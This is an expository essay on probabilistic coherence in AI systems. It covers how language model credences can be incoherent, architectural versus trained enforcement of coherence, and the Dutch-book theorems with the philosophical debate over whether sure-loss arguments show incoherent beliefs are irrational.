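# Probabilistic coherence in AI reasoners: built in by structure or learned by training

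## What is probabilistic coherence, and where in an AI system could it be enforced?

A set of probability judgements is probabilistically coherent when a single probability distribution yields all of them. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 40% is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100% in any distribution. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, writing in 1937, held that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Philosophers now call this claim probabilism, and most Bayesian philosophers accept it.

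Coherence has become a practical matter for AI because people ask language models how likely a natural disaster or a recession is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that these users may assume the answers come from one consistent picture of the world. The answers are often inconsistent. An engineer who wants coherent answers can either build the system so that it cannot give incoherent ones or train it until they become rare.

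### Credences, events and atoms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An AI system's credence is the probability that it states or that a researcher reads from its outputs. An event is anything that will turn out either true or false, such as rain in Boston tomorrow. A list of events divides the ways the world could go into atoms, the finest outcomes that the list distinguishes. Exactly one atom occurs, and every event on the list is a collection of atoms.

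With finitely many events the laws of probability come down to three requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists as non-negativity, sum-to-one and additivity. No atom has a credence below zero. The credences of all the atoms add up to 1. And the credence of an event equals the sum of the credences of the atoms inside it. (Bayesians usually add a rule for revising credences when new evidence arrives. Coherence in the sense used here concerns only the credences that an agent holds at one time.)

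Suppose that A and B are events that cannot both happen, such as victories for two rival candidates in an election with a larger field. A system gives A a credence of 0.5, B a credence of 0.3, and "A or B" a credence of 0.7. The three atoms are that A happens, that B happens, and that neither does. The first must have probability 0.5, because it is the only atom in which A is true, and the second must likewise have 0.3. Additivity then requires 0.8 for "A or B", but the system gave 0.7. No distribution over the atoms fits all three credences, so the set is incoherent.

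Any two of the three credences are coherent together. For example, 0.5 in A and 0.7 in "A or B" would be fine if the credence in B were 0.2. Incoherence proves that at least one credence is mistaken, but the axioms don't determine which, because changing any one of the three by 0.1 would make the set coherent.

Whether credences are coherent also depends on which outcomes are possible. If A and B could happen together, there would be a fourth atom, and the same credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 would fit a distribution with 0.1 for both, 0.4 for A alone, 0.2 for B alone and 0.3 for neither. They are incoherent only because A excludes B. Any person or program that checks coherence, or tries to impose it, has to get such facts from somewhere.

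Later arguments rely on a geometrical description of coherence. The three credences can be written as a point, in the order A, B, "A or B". If A happens, the truth values are (1, 0, 1); if B happens, (0, 1, 1); if neither does, (0, 0, 0). In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove de Finetti's result that a set of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible truth assignments, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the atoms. In this example, the averages fill a flat triangle inside a cube. The point (0.5, 0.3, 0.8) lies on the triangle, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system's point (0.5, 0.3, 0.7) lies slightly off it. For any list of events, the corresponding region is called the coherent set. It is convex, which means that any mixture of two coherent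 points is also coherent.

Some conditions for membership are inequalities. Hess and Levine (2024) give a weather example in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. The credence in "warm" plus the credence in "rainy", minus the credence in "warm and rainy", may not exceed 1, because that quantity is the probability of "warm or rainy". The limit holds even if nobody asks about "warm or rainy". A forecaster who gives the three events credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 breaks it, since 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2.

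Real systems make this kind of error. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models for the probability that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. In one draw, chosen because it was particularly incoherent, the model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the parts add up to 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar also note that their measure of incoherence never falls when they add events to the list. A system can therefore be called coherent only with respect to a particular list of questions. For example, a system that gives 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B passes the test if it never answers about "A or B".

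### What coherence leaves out

Coherence is different from calibration and accuracy, though they are easy to confuse. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the claims it gives a credence of 0.7 turn out true. Accuracy is how close its credences are to the truth. It is often measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. In this section, the Brier score for several events is the sum of their individual scores.

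A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be incoherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who assigns every claim the same probability, equal to the share of all claims that are true. Suppose this forecaster judges the claims "A wins", "B wins" and "A or B wins" for each of a hundred elections. If A wins 30 elections and B wins another 30, then 120 of the 300 claims are true, and answering 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated. But A and B cannot both win the same election, so coherence requires the probability of "A or B wins" to be the sum of the other two, 0.8, and the forecaster's answers are incoherent in every election. They are also uninformative, because they do not distinguish the elections A wins from those A loses.

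A forecaster can also be coherent and badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers to any set of questions are coherent because they all come from a distribution that puts its whole weight on one outcome. In the election example, a forecaster who is equally certain that B will win gives 0 to A, 1 to B and 1 to "A or B". If A wins, the Brier scores are 1, 1 and 0, a total of 2. The incoherent system's answers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 get a better total of 0.43, from scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09.

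The dogmatist is not merely a philosopher's invention. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a small language model with a penalty on incoherent answers, and in half of the first set of runs the model became consistent at the expense of the truth. Some of the failures took the form of extreme credences that agreed with one another and had little to do with the facts. In others every credence drifted to 0.5. That satisfies the rule that a statement and its negation must sum to 1, which was one of the rules in the penalty, and it conveys nothing. (It would not even count as coherent in the election, where 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B require 1 for "A or B".)

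Coherence is therefore a fairly weak requirement. Subjective Bayesians think it is the only rational requirement on a person's starting credences, while other Bayesians want further rules against bias. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes coherence as a test and a training signal for AI, but warns that a fully coherent model's beliefs could still be terrible. An advantage of testing coherence is that it requires only the credences and the logical relations among the events, whereas measuring calibration or accuracy requires a record of what happened. This is why Andrews and Sarkar could test the coherence of forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead.

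### Whose credences?

A researcher who wants to test an AI system for coherence must first decide which numbers to examine. Matta and colleagues compare three ways of obtaining a credence from a language model. The researcher can ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, ask whether the answer is true or false and compare the probabilities the model assigns to those two words, or ask the same question sixteen times and count how often the answers agree. Hess and Levine discuss a fourth method, in which a small additional function is trained to estimate a credence from the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

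These procedures are forms of elicitation, and they may give different results. Counting repeated answers, for instance, measures how variable the model's output is. Treating that as a measure of the model's uncertainty about the world requires a further assumption, which Matta and colleagues state explicitly. When the elicited credences are incoherent, the fault may lie in the procedure or in whatever serves as the model's beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar cautiously treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, whether or not those correspond to "true" beliefs. That seems the right place to start, since users act on the responses.

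A model's credence can also change with the wording of a question. If it gives A a credence of 0.5 under one wording and 0.6 under another, no single probability distribution yields both. Dragonevskiy therefore counts giving the same credence across equivalent wordings as part of coherence. Enforcing coherence then has to cover considerably more cases, because the same event can be phrased in any number of ways.

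### Three places to enforce it

A language model normally works out each answer separately. If the questions about A, B and "A or B" arrive in three different conversations, no step in the computation compares the three answers (0.5, 0.3 and 0.7). Someone who wants the answers to be consistent with each other can intervene at three points.

One place to enforce coherence is in what the model represents. Suppose that the system stores only a probability distribution over the atoms, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and answers every question, including those about A, B and "A or B", by adding up the relevant atoms. It must then give 0.8 for "A or B". This guarantees coherence for every event composed of those atoms, however badly the model has learned the probabilities. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes tests of a component of this general type, a "semantic probabilistic layer",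 which builds logical constraints into a neural network's prediction mechanism.

Another place to enforce coherence is a fixed module between the model and the user, which replaces the model's credences with coherent ones. Hess and Levine recommend projection, which selects the nearest coherent set of credences under a chosen measure of distance. If the measure is squared distance, the system's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 each move by a thirtieth, to roughly 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733. The module guarantees that its output is coherent for the events and logical relations its designers have supplied, but it doesn't make the model itself any more coherent. It also has to be able to compute the projection, and *HardNet++* (2026), which concerns constraints on neural networks in general, notes that for many problems there is no tractable way to do so.

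The remaining place to enforce coherence is the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that standard objectives score each answer by itself. They propose adding a term that scores a group of related answers together, with a weight, λ, that sets how much consistency counts relative to the original goal. In the election example, the term would penalize the model more as its credence in "A or B" moved further from the sum of its credences in A and in B. This encourages coherence on the questions used in training, and perhaps on similar ones, but doesn't guarantee it on any question.

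The first two are architectural enforcement, in which the form of the model, or of a fixed module around it, makes incoherent output impossible or removes it. The third is learned enforcement, which changes the model's parameters so that its outputs tend to be coherent. The same distinction applies to other constraints on neural networks, such as physical limits in a control system. According to *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), penalties in training do not guarantee that the network will respect the constraint, and corrections applied after training can make its results worse than they could have been. *CAffNet* instead builds a constraint layer into the network and trains the two together. The approaches can therefore be combined, so that a system's structure guarantees coherence while training teaches it which coherent credences to give.

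Some coherence may also arise without being enforced. A model that had learned the true probability of every event would be coherent automatically, since true probabilities obey the axioms. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge from ordinary training at scale if the model is flexible enough and the data broad enough, but they doubt there will be enough data. They also say that designers of neural networks used to build the properties they wanted into the architecture, as with image networks that treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Since then, by their account, architectures have evolved mainly to support scale, and developers rely on data to specify the rest. A proposal to build coherence in goes against that trend, so it needs a justification.

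Coherence needs a justification, since the dogmatist has it and the far more useful system with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 does not. The oldest justification is that an agent with incoherent credences is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets, each priced by those credences, on which the agent loses money whatever happens. If that or another justification holds up, the remaining engineering question is how to achieve coherence. A structural guarantee covers only the events somebody has listed, while a trained tendency may extend to other questions but may also fail on them.

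## What do the Dutch-book theorems prove?

The Dutch-book argument combines a theorem about betting prices with a claim about what the theorem implies for rational belief. Philosophers have argued about the claim for decades. The theorem is fairly simple mathematics, and Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008), lists numerous objections to the argument without questioning the theorem.

A credence can be turned into a price using a ticket that pays a stake of $1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in A values the ticket at 50 cents. A premise of the argument is that the agent will either buy or sell at that price. The price is proportional to the stake.

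In the election example, a system gave credences of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.7 to "A or B", where A and B cannot both win. A bettor sells the system a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys from it a ticket on "A or B". The system pays 80 cents and receives 70. If A or B wins, the system collects $1 on the winner's ticket and owes $1 on the ticket it sold. If neither wins, all three tickets are worthless. The system therefore loses 10 cents whoever wins. The three stakes add up to $3, so the loss is about 3.3 cents per dollar of total stake. The bettor only has to know that A and B cannot both win, and needs no opinion about their chances.

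### The theorem and its converse

In 1926 Ramsey remarked, more or less in passing, that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". De Finetti had the same idea independently. According to *The subjective theory*, a history of their work, de Finetti had written a full account by April 1928 and seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937, the year of his own best-known paper on the subject. The name came later. Lehman reported in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955) that bookmakers called a book bound to lose a "dutch book", though nobody is sure why.

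De Finetti's theorem shows that, for any finite list of events, there is a Dutch book against an agent's prices if and only if no probability distribution yields those prices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual proof of the first half, which takes the axioms one at a time. An agent that values a ticket at minus 10 cents will pay someone 10 cents to take it, and may then have to pay out the dollar as well. An agent that values a ticket on an event that is certain to happen at 90 cents will sell it for that, and must then pay out $1. If it values the same ticket at $1.10, it will buy the ticket at that price and get back only $1. If the price of "A or B" is lower than the prices of A and B together, the bettor makes the three bets described above, and if it is higher, the bettor reverses them.

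This proof assumes that the agent has a price for every event the axioms mention, but an agent may lack some of these prices. Hess and Levine's weather forecaster had credences of 0.8 in "warm", 0.7 in "rainy" and 0.3 in "warm and rainy", but none in "warm or rainy". Suppose it buys $1 tickets on "warm" and "rainy" for a total of $1.50 and sells one on "warm and rainy" for 30 cents, so that it has spent $1.20. It can recover at most $1, because if the day is both warm and rainy it collects $2 but owes $1. It therefore loses 20 cents if the day is warm, rainy or both, and $1.20 if the day is cold and dry. These bets form a Dutch book because the forecaster loses money in every outcome, even though the amount varies.

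Such bets always exist because the set of coherent credences is convex. Incoherent credences are a point outside this set, so a flat surface can separate that point from the set. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the stakes. In the election example, the coherent points all lie on the plane where the credences in A and B add up to the credence in "A or B". The direction perpendicular to this plane is one unit of "A or B" against one unit each of A and B, which is the bettor's portfolio.

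The second half, that coherent prices admit no Dutch book, follows from taking expectations, as *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes. Suppose the system corrects its credence in "A or B" to 0.8. Its three prices now fit a distribution that gives 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to neither. Under that distribution, each ticket's expected payoff equals its price, so any combination of purchases and sales has an expected gain of zero. For example, if the system buys two tickets on A and sells one on "A or B", it gains 80 cents if A wins, loses $1.20 if B wins and loses 20 cents if neither does. Weighted by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these amounts sum to zero. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists.

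Ramsey asserted the converse, that coherent agents are not open to Dutch books, though no proof of his survives. Lehman and Kemeny proved it independently in 1955. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), Kemeny also complained that theorists of inductive probability had adopted the axioms without justification. People who present the Dutch-book argument often leave out the converse, but the argument has no force without it. If coherent agents were also open to Dutch books, avoiding Dutch books would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to pointing out that anyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule, since those who follow it die too.

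Both halves depend on which outcomes count as possible. A program that lacked the rule that A excludes B would treat the three bets as an ordinary gamble, on which the system gains 90 cents if both candidates win. The system would still lose 10 cents every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with axioms that give probability 1 only to truths of logic. An agent can satisfy those axioms and still lose for certain by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a logical one.

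### How large is the guaranteed loss?

The theorem sorts credences into coherent and incoherent, but an error of 0.001 is surely less serious than one of 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compute how much a bettor could gain. Let pᵢ be the credence in event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in atom j and 0 if it is false. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on event i gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) if atom j occurs, and a negative bᵢ is a bet against the event. The arbitrage profit is the largest value of t that the bettor can reach in the following problem:

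maximize t, subject to

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t for every atom j,

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The first condition requires a gain of at least t whatever happens. The second caps the total stake, since otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The absolute values are not linear, but splitting each stake into an amount for the event and an amount against it removes them. The first condition has to hold for every atom, and the number of atoms grows quickly. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's stock return into four ranges, which makes 4 atoms for one day and 256 for four days.

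In the election example, the best stakes are minus a third on A, minus a third on B and plus a third on "A or B". If A wins, the bettor loses 0.167 on the first bet and gains 0.1 on each of the others, for a total profit of 0.033. The profit is the same if B wins or if neither wins.

Andrews and Sarkar show that the arbitrage profit also measures how far an agent's credences are from coherence. If the profit is d, the agent can make its credences coherent by changing each by at most d, and no smaller limit would be enough.

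To prove it, they treat the bets as a game between the bettor and an opponent who picks the outcome. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes doesn't change the game's value, because an average of payoffs is never lower than the lowest of them. If the distribution gives event i probability qᵢ, the bettor's expected gain is the sum of the terms bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). The bettor moves first in this game, but the gain is linear in each side's choice, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, so by the minimax theorem the value is the same if the opponent moves first. The bettor then sees the qᵢ and does best by putting the whole stake on the event where qᵢ and pᵢ are furthest apart, which gives an expected gain equal to that gap. The opponent therefore picks the coherent credences qᵢ that make the largest gap as small as possible.

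The election example confirms the result. The credences in A and B add up to 0.1 more than the credence in "A or B". To close that gap by changing the three credences, at least one must change by 1/30 or more. Changing each by exactly 1/30 gives 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733, which are coherent, with 0.267 left for neither candidate. The distance is therefore 0.033, which equals the profit already found, so no other set of bets could earn more.

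Projection by squared distance gave the same three values, but the two methods can give different results. If a model gives one event credences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 under three wordings, minimizing the largest change moves them all to 0.55, while minimizing squared distance moves them to their average, 0.567.

Andrews and Sarkar asked models to report credences to four decimal places. Rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005, so by the equivalence, rounding a coherent set of credences cannot create an arbitrage profit above 0.00005. In the particularly incoherent draw described earlier, the model's credence in the union of two neighbouring ranges exceeded the sum of its credences in the two ranges by 0.0334. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the union earns 0.01113 in every outcome, more than two hundred times what rounding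 could produce.

### Changing credences over time

Everything so far concerns credences held at one moment. An agent whose credences are coherent every day could still lose money because of how it changes them between days. The standard Bayesian rule for changing credences is conditionalization, which says that when an agent learns E, its new credence in any A should equal its old conditional credence in A given E. That conditional credence is the old credence in "A and E" divided by the old credence in E.

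Suppose the system has corrected its credences to 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.8 in "A or B". Early news on election night will reveal whether A or B has won, but not which. If one of them has, conditionalization requires a new credence in A of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, but the system plans to leave A at 0.5 and raise B to 0.5. Its credences will be coherent before and after the news. But a bettor who knows the plan can sell the system three tickets beforehand, each at a price that is fair by its current credences, and buy one back later if the winner is A or B.

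| Ticket | System pays | Receives if A or B wins | Receives if someone else wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if A wins | $0.50 | $0.50, by selling it back after the news | $0 |
| $0.625 if someone else wins | $0.125 | $0 | $0.625 |
| $0.125 if A or B wins | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0 |
| Total | $0.725 | $0.625 | $0.625 |

The system loses 10 cents either way. In general, the loss is the difference between the conditional credence and the planned one, multiplied by the credence in E. In this example, the loss is 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bettor reverses the bets.

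The philosopher David Lewis found this strategy, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Lewis's own version appeared in 1999. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that no such strategy works against a coherent agent that conditionalizes. The results are called diachronic because the bets take place at different times.

The bettor must be able to plan the bets in advance. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes an agent that buys a $1 ticket on some claim for 60 cents, receives evidence that lowers its credence to 0.4, and then buys a $1 ticket on the claim's negation for 60 cents. The agent has paid $1.20 for two tickets that together are certain to pay $1. Yet it has done nothing wrong, because the evidence could have gone the other way, and a bettor who knew no more than the agent could not have counted on the second sale. For the same reason, Bas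 van Fraassen objected that the theorem does not show that every agent that fails to conditionalize is irrational. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the bettor has no sure strategy against an agent with no settled plan for what it will believe after learning E. At most, the theorem shows that it is irrational to plan to update by some other rule.

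Lewis and Skyrms also assume that the pieces of evidence the agent might receive form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. The early news meets this condition because the winner is either one of A and B or neither. Gallow shows that if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, an agent that conditionalizes on them can also be Dutch-booked.

The election can be adapted to show how. Suppose an official who knows the result will truthfully announce either "the winner is A or B" or "B has lost". Both statements are true if A has won. An agent that conditionalizes on the announcement raises its credence in A from 0.5 to 0.625 after the first statement or to about 0.714 after the second, so its credence rises whatever the official announces. A bettor can therefore buy a ticket on A from the agent for 50 cents beforehand and sell the ticket back for at least 62.5 cents afterwards.

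The agent can avoid this by conditionalizing on which announcement the official chose to make, because exactly one will be made. If the official tosses a fair coin to choose between the two announcements when A has won, the correct new credence in A is about 0.455 after the first announcement and 0.556 after the second.

Later theorems relax other assumptions. Lewis's proof assumes that whatever the agent learns is true. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) proves a version for agents that may learn something false. Similar theorems and converse theorems exist for Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which covers experiences that change an agent's credences without making it certain of anything.

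### Infinitely many bets

De Finetti's theorem allows only finitely many bets. In a lottery that draws one number from all the whole numbers, an agent could have a credence of zero in each number and still be certain that some number will come up. No finite set of bets guarantees this agent a loss, but an infinite set can. For each number, the agent sells for $0 a ticket that pays $1 if that number is drawn. It also buys for $1 a ticket that pays $1 if any number is drawn. Whichever number comes up, the agent gets its dollar back but owes $1 on that number, so it ends up $1 poorer.

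This agent violates countable additivity, which extends the additivity axiom to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage refused to require it of rational beliefs. Countable additivity rules out treating infinitely many possibilities as equally likely, though doing so can seem reasonable when nothing favours one over another.

Infinite sets of bets can also guarantee a loss for agents that satisfy countable additivity. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* analyses an example by the philosopher Vann McGee involving repeated tosses of a fair coin. On the first bet, the agent loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails. On the second, it loses £4 if the first toss is tails and wins £12 if tails first appears on the second toss. The bets continue like this, with growing sums, and each has an expected value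 of plus £1. But the agent loses exactly £1 overall on any sequence of tosses. If the first toss is tails, it wins £3 on the first bet and loses £4 on the second. If the first toss is heads, it loses £1 on the first bet, and the bet after any later win cancels that win. For example, when tails first appears on the second toss, the agent wins £12 on the second bet and loses £12 on the third.

Lopez-Wild attributes the problem to the unlimited sums. The first n bets have a total expected value of £n, which grows without limit, but the whole infinite collection is worth minus £1. Lopez-Wild proposes allowing only infinite collections whose expected value is the limit of the expected values of their finite parts. Under that restriction, an agent whose credences satisfy the finite axioms is open to a Dutch book exactly when it violates countable additivity. The finite theorem is enough for testing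 an AI system, because a test can include only finitely many questions.

### The premises behind the bets

The theorem supports a conclusion about how an agent ought to think only when combined with further premises, and critics have attacked all of those premises.

The theorem is about prices, so one premise has to connect prices with credences. The usual premise is that an agent with a credence of 0.5 in A regards 50 cents as the right price for a $1 ticket on A, whether it is buying or selling. An agent that bought only at 5 cents below the price that matches its credence, and sold only at 5 cents above, would escape the Dutch book in the election example, even though its credences would be just as incoherent. It would pay 70 cents for its tickets on A and B together and receive 75 cents for the ticket on "A or B".

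Another premise is that a package of bets is worth the sum of what its parts are worth separately, which Hájek calls the package principle. The system in the election example judged three separate bets to be fair, and the claim that it accepted a sure loss depends on adding those judgements together.

The argument also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. This is false for someone who needs exactly $1 for the bus home and would reasonably gamble at poor odds to get it. Such a person's betting prices need not be additive even if their credences are. Stating the bets in units of the agent's utility instead of dollars would avoid the problem, but Hájek points out that the usual way of defining utility already involves a separate argument for probabilism, which would make the Dutch book argument superfluous.

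Finally, the agent has to take every bet that it prices as fair. A fair bet gives it no reason to accept, but this part of the premise can be weakened, because the bettor can offer better terms and still profit. If the agent buys A at 47 cents and B at 27, and sells "A or B" at 73, each bet looks favourable by its own credences and it still loses a cent. The argument does need an agent that bets. A language model that states probabilities and never trades on them loses no money, so Andrews and Sarkar treat their "profits" as a measure of incoherence, not as money anyone could earn.

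## Does a guaranteed loss show that incoherent beliefs are irrational?

Written out in full, the argument from the Dutch-book theorem to probabilism goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with a credence of q in a proposition should find it acceptable to buy or sell a $1 ticket on that proposition for q dollars.
2. If an agent should find each of several bets acceptable, it should find the whole package acceptable.
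3. An agent with incoherent credences should therefore accept some package that loses money in every outcome. No such package exists for an agent with coherent credences.
4. Credences are irrational if they make a sure loss acceptable when other credences would not.
5. So incoherent credences are irrational.

The theorem and its converse supply only the third step, so the conclusion also depends on premises 1, 2 and 4.

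### Does a credence fix a price?

Ramsey saw that people may not bother with very small bets, and large ones can frighten them for reasons unrelated to their credences. De Finetti limited the stakes for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, citing Rowbottom (2007), that a seller gets the money now and pays out later, so 50 cents may be a good price for selling a ticket but a poor one for buying it. These objections are mostly about money, and a defender can answer that the link between credence and price only has to hold when other things are equal.

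Some propositions still cause trouble for the betting argument. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, considers the proposition that the agent will buy no bets today. The agent may be almost certain of this, but it would be foolish to pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays out if it is true, because buying the ticket makes it worthless. Schwarz applies the betting argument only to propositions in which the agent's credence stays the same when the agent bets, and assumes that the same laws govern all the others. Richard Jeffrey similarly thought that the laws of probability ought to be the same for distant planets as for ball games, even though nobody will live to settle a bet about the planets.

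Mathematical claims are harder to deal with. Someone may know that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood without knowing which. A credence of 0.5 seems sensible, yet this person knows that 50 cents is the wrong price, since the ticket is certain to be worth either a dollar or nothing. Anyone who has worked out the answer can take the 50 cents. Pettigrew (2020) would not count this as a Dutch book in the relevant sense, because he requires a loss in every world that is possible as far as the agent knows. That spares the puzzled mathematician, but it also means that avoiding Dutch books no longer requires certainty about every logical truth. (A further objection is that an agent that works out expected utilities from incoherent credences may not arrive at these prices at all.)

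### Books that guarantee a gain

Hájek argues that the usual version of the Dutch book argument is invalid. Suppose a bettor in the election example reverses the trades in the Dutch book. The system then sells tickets on A and B for a total of 80 cents, buys one on "A or B" for 70, and gains 10 cents whoever wins. Hájek calls this a Czech book. Any Dutch book becomes a Czech book if the two sides swap places, so incoherent agents can have guaranteed gains that coherent agents betting at exactly fair prices cannot. If the possibility of a sure loss counted against incoherence, the possibility of a sure gain would seem to count equally in its favour.

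Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that agents accept bets that are favourable by their own credences as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent agent can then make a sure gain too. If the system raises its credence in "A or B" to 0.8, it will still sell the tickets on A and B at their fair prices of 50 and 30 cents, and will pay 70 cents for a ticket it values at 80, making the same 10 cents. The proof of the converse theorem still rules out sure losses, because each bet the system accepts has an expected gain of zero or more.

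| Bets the agent accepts | Credences | Can it lose for certain? | Can it gain for certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only fair ones | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Only fair ones | Coherent | No | No |
| Fair or favourable ones | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or favourable ones | Coherent | No | Yes |

The repair defeats the parallel argument for incoherence. A package of bets that yields a gain in every outcome has a positive expected value under any coherent credences, so a coherent agent that evaluates whole packages never has to turn such a package down. But the repair doesn't show that being open to a sure loss is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent surrounded by generous bettors might still benefit from being incoherent, because its incoherence attracts their offers.

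### Bets that an agent could refuse

An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bettor. David Lewis remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". An agent that does meet one can decline to bet.

Jackson and Pargetter (1976) answered with a situation in which betting is compulsory. The agent must announce prices, and an opponent then chooses the stakes and which side to take. Incoherent prices look plainly irrational here if the opponent is trying to win. However, this only gives the agent a reason to announce coherent prices, which it could do while its beliefs remained incoherent, much as a shopkeeper can price goods without any opinion of what they are worth. It also doesn't follow that incoherence is irrational for agents that don't have to bet.

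In 1986, Frederic Schick published an objection to the package principle, the second premise above. After buying tickets on A and B, the system can refuse to sell "A or B" for 70 cents because that sale would complete a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

The objection applies only to additivity. An agent that values a guaranteed dollar at 90 cents breaks a different axiom, and a single bet is enough to exploit it. But the language model broke additivity in its forecast of stock returns.

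There is a good reply to Schick if the system cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The three bets then do not affect each other's value in the way that a left shoe and a right shoe do. The system values each bet at zero when it considers them separately, but it values the whole package at minus 10 cents because the package loses 10 cents in every outcome. This difference comes from its incoherent credences. Schick is right that the system can keep its money by refusing the last bet, but it still has two conflicting valuations of the same package.

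To refuse a set of bets that guarantees a loss, the agent must also consider the bets together. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that a logically competent agent can be exploited this way only if it decides on the bets one by one. A person at a betting counter can usually consider them together, but a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation can't unless someone gives it a record of its other answers.

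### Does the book reveal an inconsistency?

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument say that the loss is not what makes incoherent beliefs irrational. Just before Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor, he wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Brian Skyrms took this to be Ramsey's real argument and the Dutch book to be an illustration of it.

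Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops this reading. He calls the flaw divided-mind inconsistency, which means valuing the same thing in two different ways at the same time. In the election example, tickets on A and B together pay exactly what a ticket on "A or B" pays, whoever wins, but the system values the pair at 80 cents and the single ticket at 70. The bettor sells it the pair and buys the single ticket from it at those prices. In Armendt's view, the rarity of such bettors doesn't matter, because the bets only illustrate the flaw. He allows that a large enough reward could make it worth being inconsistent, but that would only show that a rational choice can produce an irrational belief.

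Not every incoherent agent clearly has a divided mind. For example, the forecaster that gives every claim a credence of 0.4 prices each individual ticket at 40 cents. A conflict appears only when someone adds its prices for A and B and compares the total, 80 cents, with its price of 40 cents for "A or B". So even on this reading, the argument needs the package principle, which is reasonable for an agent that cares only about money but is not a truth of logic.

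Christensen objects that if a guaranteed loss reveals inconsistent valuation, the fault lies in the agent's preferences. It lies in the agent's beliefs only if having a belief includes having certain preferences. De Finetti accepted something like this, since he defined credences by betting behaviour. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, replies that beliefs tend to produce the matching preferences but may fail to. If a strong belief in A had to include all its normal effects, it would also have to include a strong belief in "A or B". Nobody could then be more confident of A than of "A or B", and there would be no need for a rule against it. Christensen also imagines agents with beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought A more likely than "A or B", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it would never value a bet.

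Christensen and others therefore tried to remove preferences from the argument. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach held that having a credence of 0.5 in A means regarding 50 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Incoherent credences are then claims about fairness that cannot all be true, which looks much like ordinary logical inconsistency. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* takes a similar approach and explicitly adds an additivity assumption, without which a sure loss would not contradict the fairness of the separate bets. But an agent can have credences without a concept of a fair bet, and the puzzled mathematician has a credence of 0.5 while knowing that 50 cents is not the fair price.

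Christensen makes the weaker claim that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning that it would justify the agent in judging them fair, other things being equal, even if the agent never does so. If reasoning alone can show that the odds guarantee a loss, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. He uses this argument to support the axioms with intuitions about bets that people have without knowing any probability theory, and doesn't consider it a proof.

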